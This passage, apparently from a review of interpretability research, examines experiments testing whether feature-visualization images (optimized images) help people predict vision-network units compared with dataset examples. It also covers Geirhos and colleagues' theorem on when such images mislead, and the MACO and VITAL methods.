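The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them lay people, and used 80 channels, 20 of them from the first experiment. It also varied how many pictures the participants saw and whether these included pictures that lower the activation.

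| Pictures shown | Optimized images, percent correct | Dataset examples, percent correct |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: nine strongest, nine weakest | 82 | 92 |
| Second experiment: nine strongest, nine weakest | 72 | 91 |
| Second experiment: one strongest | 64 | 73 |

Dataset examples did better in all four formats of the second experiment. The size of their lead is less certain, because it grew from 10 to 19 points between two experiments that used the same format but different groups of participants and mostly different channels.

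Lay people did about as well as experts, so a lack of training alone doesn't explain why optimized images helped less than dataset examples. The choice of channels wasn't the main problem either. The first experiment included nine channels whose pictures Google's researchers or the Tübingen group considered especially easy to interpret. Participants did slightly better on these than on the 36 random channels, but even on these they did better with dataset examples than with optimized images.

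The averages don't show how much results varied between channels. For one channel, only four of the ten participants chose correctly with optimized images, but nine did with dataset examples. For another, the numbers were reversed. With so few answers per channel, chance could explain part of this variation, but optimized images may still be the better guide to some channels. The easiest channels seemed to respond to clear shapes or parts of objects. Borowski and her co-authors were often surprised that participants had chosen correctly, and could not explain how they had done it.

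The optimized images were less helpful, perhaps partly because they were so extreme. They typically activated a channel about ten times as strongly as the best photographs did. The group tried stopping the optimization when the activation matched that of the photographs, but the resulting images had little contrast and showed hardly any meaningful features.

Participants also rated how well the optimized images for three channels explained the photographs that activated those channels. The ratings varied widely and were neutral on average, although all three channels came from Google's selection of interpretable examples.

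### Covering part of a photograph

Supporters of optimized images could reply that picking the right photograph doesn't require knowing what in it excites the channel. A photograph of a dog contains eyes, fur and perhaps grass, while an optimized image should contain only what raises the activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this supposed advantage in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*

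The researchers took a photograph that strongly excited a GoogLeNet channel and covered part of it with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels, about 16 percent of the image. They tried every position and kept two versions, the one with the highest activation and the one with the lowest. Participants had to choose the version that excited the channel more. For example, the uncovered photograph might give an activation of 10, which falls to 3 when the square covers a dog's head and to 9.8 when it covers a corner of the lawn. The right choice is the version with the covered lawn, and a participant who knows the channel responds to dogs' heads should find it easily.

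The experiment used 18 channels and five groups of 50 people recruited online. One group saw nine optimized images for each channel, another saw nine dataset examples, and a third saw a mix of both. The fourth saw dataset examples with everything blurred except the patch that activated the channel most, and the fifth saw no explanatory pictures.

| Basis for the choice | Percent correct |
|---|---|
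| No explanatory pictures | 60 |
| Optimized images | 67 |
| Dataset examples, the mixture or the blurred photographs | 66 to 67 |
| Rule: keep the main object visible | 63 |
| Rule: cover the more uniform area | 63 |

The optimized images helped a little, but no more than the other pictures. People answered correctly in 67% of trials with the optimized images and 60% without any pictures. Even the lower figure beat chance, presumably because people could guess that an object matters more than the sky behind it. If the optimized images made the answer clear in a share k of the trials and people otherwise did as well as without pictures, then 0.60 + 0.40k = 0.67, so k is about 0.18, or fewer than one trial in five.

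The last two rows show how accurate a participant could be by following a fixed rule, with no information about the channel. To apply the first rule, three of the researchers judged which square hid less of the main object. About a third of the trials had no clear answer, so the researchers used a random choice for those. A majority vote among the three would have raised the rule's accuracy to 70 percent, above the average of any group that saw pictures. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a vote among three people is less noisy than one person's answer, but it does show how much of the task people can solve just by knowing that vision networks tend to respond to objects.

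The study's two first authors also took the test. They had designed the task and saw the same photographs repeatedly, yet they did only 1 to 6 percent better than the recruits, so carelessness among the recruits is unlikely to explain the low scores.

The task may still have been too hard for any picture to help much. Even the blurred photographs, which pointed directly to the important patch, raised accuracy no further. In some trials, the two covered versions produced similar activations, and people tended to do better when the difference was larger. The square also covers too much to separate details that lie close together. An optimized image might reveal that a channel responds to an eye and not to the rest of the face, but a square that hides the whole face would not test this. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledged that squares of a fixed size limit the precision of the test.

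### Newer and larger networks

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested the hope that networks developed after GoogLeNet (2014) would be easier to understand. The hope was reasonable because a larger network has more units, so it could use a separate unit for each feature instead of having one unit respond to several. Networks trained on more images also tend to make decisions more like people's.

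They went back to the choice between two photographs and compared nine networks:

- GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights
- four other convolutional networks trained on ImageNet: ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201 and ConvNeXt-B, the last with 89 million weights
- a ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial examples
- ViT-B, a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to one another instead of using convolutions
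- versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B trained on 400 million captioned images with a method called CLIP

The study collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed all the quality checks. Thirty people judged each unit. With dataset examples, people chose correctly about 80 percent of the time for every network. They did no better on any network than on GoogLeNet, and slightly worse on ConvNeXt and the vision transformers. Most of the differences between networks were too small to be statistically significant, so the evidence that newer networks are harder to interpret is weaker than the evidence that they are no easier.

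Dataset examples were more helpful than optimized images for every network on which the group tested both. The group did not test optimized images for the two transformers because the usual method gave incoherent results. Optimized images were significantly more helpful for the ResNet-50 trained against adversarial examples than for the ordinary one. This fits the earlier finding by Goodfellow's group that such training makes a network's weights easier to interpret.

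GoogLeNet's optimized images compared well with those of the other networks, but this may partly be due to the recipe used to make them. Researchers had developed it mainly on GoogLeNet, and the same settings worked poorly on other networks. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each unit, and made sure the images activated the unit at least as strongly as the best photographs. The other choices, which they left unchanged, may still favour GoogLeNet. However, GoogLeNet compared equally well with the other networks when dataset examples were used, and the recipe can't explain that result.

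All these results come from the easiest version of the task, which uses photographs from the extreme ends of a unit's range. For the ordinary ResNet-50 and its CLIP version, the group also used less extreme photographs, beginning at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Although a photograph at that level still activates the unit more than 99% of others do, accuracy dropped sharply with dataset examples and fell almost to chance with optimized images.

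Less extreme photographs may excite the unit for a different reason, in which case a picture of what excites it most couldn't have helped people predict its response to them. The group checked for this by plotting how often each level of activation occurred, and found a single smooth peak instead of separate groups. But two unrelated features can produce activations in the same range, so the unit may still respond to both. Either way, a researcher who relies on the picture will misjudge most of the photographs that excite the unit.

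The participants also rated their confidence, which was a poor guide to accuracy when they saw optimized images. With these images, confident answers were more often right than hesitant ones for at most two networks, compared with almost all the networks when participants saw dataset examples.

### Answering without understanding the unit

Participants choosing between two photographs also see pictures that lower the unit's activation. If several of these show corn and one of the two photographs does too, the other must be the right answer, and participants can pick it without knowing what excites the unit. Some participants in the first Tübingen experiment said they had ruled out photographs this way.

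*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this shortcut contributes. The study examined vision foundation models, which are large networks trained to serve many tasks. The researchers repeated the 2023 task for ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, but replaced the photographs that excite the unit most with ones from the middle of its range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. People can learn little or nothing from these about what excites the unit. The researchers kept the pictures that lower the activation. If the task measured only people's understanding of what excites the unit, accuracy should have dropped to 50 percent.

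| | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Original task (2023), percent correct | 83 | 80 |
| Informative pictures removed, percent correct | 60.0 | 53.6 |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 58.1 to 62.0 | 51.3 to 55.9 |
| Trials without informative pictures | 2,480 | 1,840 |

Accuracy stayed above chance for both networks. Without informative pictures of what excites the unit, people can apparently still get 10 of the 33 points above chance for ResNet-50 and 3.6 of the 30 for the transformer. The earlier "no pictures" condition could not show this because it removed both sets of pictures at once.

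Colin and colleagues then subtracted the new baselines from the original scores. This puts the transformer ahead, at about 26 points above its baseline compared with 23 for ResNet-50, and they concluded that the ranking of the two networks reverses. But the result depends on how one corrects for the baseline. ResNet-50 has a higher baseline, so it has less room to improve. With the informative pictures, both networks gained about 57 percent of the possible improvement (23/40 for ResNet-50 and 26.4/46.4 for the transformer). The control experiment is good evidence against comparing raw scores between networks, but it doesn't show that the transformer is easier to interpret.

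Ruling out photographs also can't explain why participants did better with dataset examples than with optimized images. Some trials in the second Tübingen experiment included no pictures that lower the channel's activation, only ones that excite it. Participants still did better with dataset examples in those trials. When they saw a single picture, their accuracy was 73 percent with a dataset example and 64 percent with an optimized image.

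A more serious concern is that people may match photographs by subject. Suppose a channel responds to fur, and the photographs that excite it most all show dogs. If the two new photographs show a dog and a bus, a participant will choose the dog without knowing whether the fur, the snout or the grass matters. An optimized image that shows only fur describes the channel more exactly, but this doesn't improve the participant's score and may even lower it, because a patch of fur is harder to match to a photograph of a dog than another photograph of a dog is.

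The covering task avoids this problem because both choices show the same photograph. On this task, dataset examples lost their lead and did about as well as optimized images, as one would expect if the lead came largely from matching subjects. But the covering task was harder, and accuracy with every kind of picture was close to the 60 percent baseline, so a real difference could have gone unnoticed.

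In 2021, the group also checked how often the dataset examples shared an ImageNet label with the photograph in the covering task, and found little overlap. This shows that the task required more than naming ImageNet classes. It is weaker evidence that people weren't matching the images by subject, because ImageNet's labels are very specific. A Pomeranian and an Afghan hound have different labels, but most people would group both as dogs.

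Borowski's group considered the related complaint that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test also uses photographs. They replied that explanations of a network are mainly meant to cover how it behaves on natural images. That is a fair reply for anyone who wants to know what a unit will do in ordinary use, but it is less convincing for someone looking for unexpected patterns that can also excite the unit.

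Despite these objections, the experiments support the claim that optimized images are better than no explanation, at least for GoogLeNet. The images helped people a lot in choosing between very different photographs, but only a little in judging the effect of covering part of one. No experiment found that optimized images work better than dataset examples on average. There is strong evidence that they work worse for choosing between photographs, but none for the covering task. The result for photographs held across several networks, both in the laboratory and online.

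### Asking people to point and describe

Colin and colleagues studied features from sparse autoencoders rather than single units. They replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks that participants can't solve by ruling out a wrong option. In one, participants click where a feature should be active in a new photograph. In the other, they describe the feature in words.

For the clicking task, the researchers made a heatmap of each new photograph by hiding random parts of it and measuring how the feature's activation changed. A click on a spot with average heatmap value scored 50, and a click on the strongest spot scored 100. An ordinary vision transformer trained with ImageNet labels had a median score of 86, while four foundation models of similar size scored between 71 and 80. The ordinary transformer also did better on the descriptions. People found it easier to locate features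 that were active only in small regions. The study included only six networks, so this pattern could have other causes.

The difference between the networks is less certain than it looks from these scores, because the heatmap only estimates where the feature is active. When the group scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, the ordinary transformer still came first, but its lead over the best foundation model shrank from about 6 points to 1.4.

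People's confidence was again a poor guide to their performance. Of the six networks in the study, people were most confident describing the features of DINOv2, a foundation model trained without labels, but DINOv2 had the lowest score on the clicking task.

These tasks test understanding more directly, but they don't show how much the optimized images help. Every participant saw an optimized image, nine dataset examples and nine heatmaps. Repeating the clicking task without the optimized image would show whether that image helps. In the 2021 covering task, a mix of four optimized images and five dataset examples helped no more than either kind alone.

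### Uses other than prediction

Researchers who study circuits use a unit's pictures to decide what to test next. They don't normally look at the pictures for a few seconds and then choose between two photographs. The optimized image for the curve detector 3b:379, for example, helped rule out the idea that it detects clocks. In the Tübingen task, someone who believed it was a clock detector might often have chosen correctly, since many of the photographs that activate the channel most strongly show clocks. A test based on strongly activating photographs can therefore give good scores to people with a wrong description and fail to measure the benefit of a picture that corrects it.

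Borowski and colleagues wrote that their task was only one way to measure how informative the pictures are, and that it does not show whether the pictures help with other work, such as comparing networks.

Optimized images may still be useful as a source of hypotheses, but there is less experimental support for that use than for the Tübingen results on prediction. The evidence for it comes from individual examples, such as the curve detector, the channel that also responded to flowers, and the captioning network that did not need a bird. Participants in the experiments above predicted or described what a unit or feature responds to, but they did not have to propose a new test and see whether the result changed their minds.

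## When is an optimized image a false guide to a unit?

An optimized image shows what excites a unit most, but a network in use receives ordinary photographs, which seldom bring a unit near its highest activation. In the Tübingen experiments, optimized images pushed activations far beyond the range that ordinary photographs produce. Bladon and Bent found a similar gap in their brain model between the optimized face image and both a photograph and a line drawing of a face, though they tried only one of each. They warn that anyone who uses such extremes to infer what the brain region encodes may instead describe adversarial features of the model.

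A picture can therefore be right about the extreme and wrong about ordinary use. Suppose a unit's input is a single number x between 0 and 10, and its activation is

f(x) = 3 exp(−(x − 3)²/2) + 10 exp(−50(x − 9)²)

where exp(z) means e to the power of z. The first term is a broad hump that reaches 3 at x = 3 and is still at 1.8 one unit to either side. The second is a narrow peak that reaches 10 at x = 9 but drops to about 1.4 by x = 8.8. If activation maximization finds the highest point, it returns x = 9. But if all photographs lie between 0 and 6, the peak plays no part in ordinary use, and the picture leaves out the hump, which accounts for everything the unit does there. Another unit with the same peak and no hump would have the same optimized image, yet it would stay silent for every photograph.

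A unit with several facets also has more than one peak, but photographs reach those peaks, so dataset examples can reveal them. The peak at x = 9 is more like a fooling image, because no photograph comes close to it.

### Does the network process both kinds of image alike?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, looked for this problem in GoogLeNet, a standard network. They reasoned that if an optimized image for "cat" explains how the network processes photographs of cats, it should activate much the same units in the lower layers as those photographs do. They used Google's 2017 method to make images for units in the last layer, where the class labels show what each unit should respond to.

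In each layer, they compared three kinds of pairs: two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a photograph with an optimized image for its class. They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the activations for each image from lowest to highest and compares the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. They rescaled the results so that same-class photographs score 1 and different-class photographs score 0. For example, if the correlations in some layer are 0.50 for the same class, 0.40 for different classes and 0.42 for optimized images, the optimized images score (0.42 − 0.40)/(0.50 − 0.40) = 0.2.

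The largest layer has 802,816 activations, and the group estimated that comparing all the photographs would take about 1,800 years. So they chose ten classes at random, made ten optimized images for each, and computed only a fraction of the possible comparisons.

In the first two thirds of the layers, the optimized images scored roughly zero for similarity, meaning that a photograph of a cat had about as little in common with an optimized cat image as with a photograph of a pizza. The similarity rose in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualization "does not explain how neural networks process natural images".

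They accept that an optimized image may differ from photographs in simple features such as edges. But they argue that a useful image should match photographs in the middle layers of the network, which respond to parts of objects, and the low scores extend into those layers.

An anonymous reviewer asked whether the optimized images did badly only because they are unusual, so the group repeated the photograph comparisons with two other collections. One was a newer set of photographs of the ImageNet classes, on which standard networks are 10 to 15 percent less accurate, and the other contained only photographs of things outside those classes. In both, photographs of the same class still resembled each other more than ImageNet photographs resembled optimized images, except in the last few layers. Moderate unfamiliarity therefore doesn't explain the result, though the group noted that optimized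 images may differ from ordinary photographs much more than either collection does.

The score also depends on both whether an image contains the features of its class and whether it looks like a photograph. Photographs of a cat and a pizza share natural textures and lighting, which an optimized image lacks. An optimized cat image could activate units for paws and ears and still score zero if its strange textures changed enough other activations. Comparing cat photographs with images optimized for cats and for pizzas would help separate these two effects, but the paper reports no such comparison. The experiment is good evidence that the network's overall response to optimized images is abnormal, but weaker evidence that the features a viewer recognizes in them play no part in processing photographs. It also covers only class units in one network, while circuits research relies mostly on pictures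 of hidden units.

A high score would not prove that a picture is accurate either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of training photographs in which every cow stands on grass. Optimizing an image for a unit that responds only to grass might produce a realistic picture of cows on grass. The network would process this picture much like a photograph, but a viewer would probably take the unit for a cow detector.

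Researchers have also altered networks so that the optimized images mislead while the networks' behaviour on photographs stays nearly the same.

### What must a viewer already know about the unit?

Geirhos and colleagues then asked when knowing a unit's maximum is enough to predict its other values. Their argument has four steps:

1. To understand a unit, a viewer must be able to predict something about its activation for a new image.
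2. Suppose the search works perfectly, so that the viewer knows the inputs with the highest and lowest activations, and both activations.
3. The viewer may turn these four facts into predictions by any rule, and may also know what general type of function the unit computes.
4. If two functions of that type share the four facts but differ elsewhere, the rule makes the same predictions for both, so it must be wrong about at least one.

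Optimized images can be a false guide when two units share the same images but respond differently to other inputs. Suppose a unit with one input, x, has its lowest activation, 0, at x = 0 and its highest, 1, at x = 1. Its activation could stay at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rise in a straight line to 1, or it could rise in a straight line to 1 by x = 0.5 and stay there. At x = 0.5, the activation is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so any prediction is off by at least 0.5 in one of them. A viewer who always guesses 0.5, without looking at the images, is never off by more than 0.5.

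Both functions are piecewise linear and never decrease, and a neural network can compute either one exactly. Knowing that a unit has these properties is therefore not enough for a viewer to always tell whether a new activation is closer to the unit's highest or lowest value. The table shows which kinds of knowledge would be enough.

| What the viewer knows about the function | Enough? |
|---|---|
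| Nothing, or only that it belongs to a neural network | No |
| It consists of straight pieces | No |
| It never falls, or never rises | No |
| It is convex (a line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph) | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | Only if the limit is low |
| It is a weighted sum plus a constant, with several inputs | No |
| It is a weighted sum plus a constant, with one input | Yes |
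| It is constant | Yes |

The limit on the slope rules out sudden changes. In the example, both functions have a maximum slope of 2. If the viewer knew that the slope never exceeded 1, only the straight line from 0 to 1 would remain possible.

The "no" for weighted sums, the simplest units, depends on how the proof constrains the image. The proof limits each pixel to a range from 0 to 1, so the search pushes every pixel with a nonzero weight to one end of that range. The best image then shows only whether each weight is positive or negative. If the image's norm is fixed instead, activation maximization returns a linear unit's weights. Geirhos and colleagues note that adding regularization could also make the prediction reliable for weighted sums.

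The theorem shows that an optimized image can mislead a viewer about a unit, but not that this is common. Geirhos and colleagues say that estimating how often training produces such units would require a much better understanding of which functions networks tend to learn. The theorem is compatible with the human experiments, in which people predicted activations better than chance. The units in those experiments may suit the way people interpret pictures, but a viewer cannot know in advance which units do.

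The theorem is not a reason to prefer dataset examples either. Two functions can respond most strongly to the same ten photographs and still differ on others, and Geirhos and colleagues say their proof extends to this case. They recommend using optimized images to explore a network but not to confirm an explanation, and always combining them with other methods, including dataset examples.

If simple functions are easier to predict from their maximum, units that behave more linearly should be easier to interpret. The group checked this for 84 GoogLeNet units, using people's scores from the 2023 Tübingen study. They started searches from photographs and measured how much the gradient changed direction in the first steps. People did better on units whose gradient changed direction less, with a rank correlation of −0.36. But their scores were unrelated to how far the whole search strayed from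 a straight line, so the group called the evidence preliminary.

### Fixing the strength of every wave

One response is to keep the search away from unnatural extremes. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that Google's 2017 recipe gave images for a vision transformer far more fine detail than photographs have. Their own method, MACO, also describes the image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude r, its strength, and a phase φ, which determines where its crests lie. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over natural images and searches only for the phases that maximize

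a(F⁻¹(r exp(iφ)))

where a is the unit's activation, i is the square root of −1, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image. At each step, the program also adds noise and feeds the network a random crop, on average a quarter of the image.

Along a row of pixels, a wave might be 5 cos(kx + φ), where k sets the spacing of its crests. The search can move the crests by changing φ, but the wave's strength stays at 5. The 2017 basis only slowed the growth of fine waves, while MACO prevents it. MACO can still draw a sharp edge by lining up the crests of many waves in one place. But if a unit responds to strong, fine stripes across the whole image, MACO cannot show them at full strength. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that informative pictures, including those that reveal a network's reliance on misleading cues, may need to depart from the spectrum of natural images.

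They compared MACO with the 2017 method on 500 class images for each of three networks. The table gives the range across the networks and, for transferability, across six other classifiers.

| Measure | What it compares | 2017 method | MACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility score (lower is better) | Distance from photographs of the class, in a network's intermediate layers | 1,815–1,837 | 1,097–1,473 |
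| FID (lower is better) | Overall distribution of features in the images and in photographs | 250–318 | 231–313 |
| Transferability (percent) | How often another classifier recognizes the intended class | 20–64 | 48–97 |

All three mainly measure visual plausibility. If a network had learned to recognize llamas by a fence in the background, an accurate picture of its "llama" unit might show only a fence and would probably score badly on all three. Fel and colleagues themselves caution that realistic images do not necessarily explain a network well.

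They also found that removing the crops and noise from MACO raised the class score from about 5 to 11.7 but made the images less like photographs on both distance measures. The most plausible image is therefore not the strongest stimulus. This may be an advantage for someone interested in ordinary use, since the strongest stimuli are the least like the network's normal inputs.

A test with 174 people comes closer to measuring faithfulness. In a version of the Tübingen covering task, they chose which of two partly covered copies of a photograph would excite a class unit more. Seeing MACO images raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of about 2.5 compared with seeing no pictures, or 2 when a mask hid the less important parts of the images. Images from the 2017 method made no significant difference.

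But the units stood for classes such as "broccoli" and "llama". A participant who recognized broccoli in the picture could often choose the copy that left the broccoli visible, without learning which features of broccoli the unit responds to. This would not always work, because in some trials both squares covered parts of the same object. The study had no group that was given only the word "broccoli", so it did not measure how much the pictures add to the class name.

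### Matching the features of photographs

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) replaced activation maximization with a search for an image that produces a similar distribution of activations in the layers below the unit to that of reference photographs. The references are random images of the class for a class unit, and the patches that excite the unit most for a hidden one.

For each channel, the method sorts the activations from the image and from the references by size and pairs them by rank. Suppose a channel that detects eyes has activations of 9, 1, 8 and 7 at four positions in the image, while the sorted reference values are 5, 1, 0 and 0. The targets for the four positions are 5, 0, 1 and 0, and the average squared error is (16 + 1 + 49 + 49)/4, or about 29. To reduce this error, the search has to weaken the extra eyes and the exaggerated response to the remaining one. Since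 the comparison ignores position, it doesn't determine where the eye should be. This may contribute to the difficulty with complex spatial arrangements that Görgün and colleagues report for all the methods they tested, including their own.

Matching alone would also copy irrelevant surroundings. If the patches that excite a beak detector often contain grass, the image would contain grass too. For hidden units, the method therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit. A grass channel with almost no relevance then has little influence on the image. This addresses a weakness of dataset examples, which show the grass along with the beak, but it depends on how accurate the relevance estimates are.

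The table shows results for class images from ResNet-50. DeepInversion is an earlier method that also uses feature statistics, and CLIP is a separate network that matches images with text.

| Measure | 2017 method | MACO | DeepInversion | VITAL | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 recognizes the class (percent) | 21.3 | 29.4 | 100 | 99.9 | – |
| FID (lower is better) | 422 | 361 | 36 | 59 | – |
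| CLIP recognizes the class (percent) | 6.7 | 12.9 | 29.9 | 66.6 | 69.1 |

Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that FID is aligned with their objective, since both compare distributions of features. CLIP is a more independent check, but it tests whether the image is recognizable, not whether it describes ResNet-50. The results also depend heavily on the set-up. MACO scored low in this comparison, but in its developers' own tests, other classifiers recognized 82 to 97 percent of its images for a related network.

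In the main user study by Görgün and colleagues, 58 participants rated how well images fitted a class name, rated how well images for hidden units matched photographs that excite those units, and described images in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks, but none tested whether people could predict a unit's response. The second task also favours VITAL, because the method builds its images to resemble such photographs. Görgün and colleagues say the field still lacks clearly defined metrics.

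For class units, the main version of VITAL uses neither the unit's score nor relevance estimates. If someone swapped the weights of the "zebra" and "broccoli" units, the method would still turn zebra photographs into a picture of a zebra. Such a picture shows which features zebra photographs activate in the layers below, but not which of them the "zebra" unit uses. For hidden units, the relevance estimates do make the picture depend on the unit. One could measure how much by keeping the same reference patches and changing the unit, much as Mahendran and Vedaldi did with deconvnet pictures. If the pictures hardly changed, most of their content would come from the photographs.
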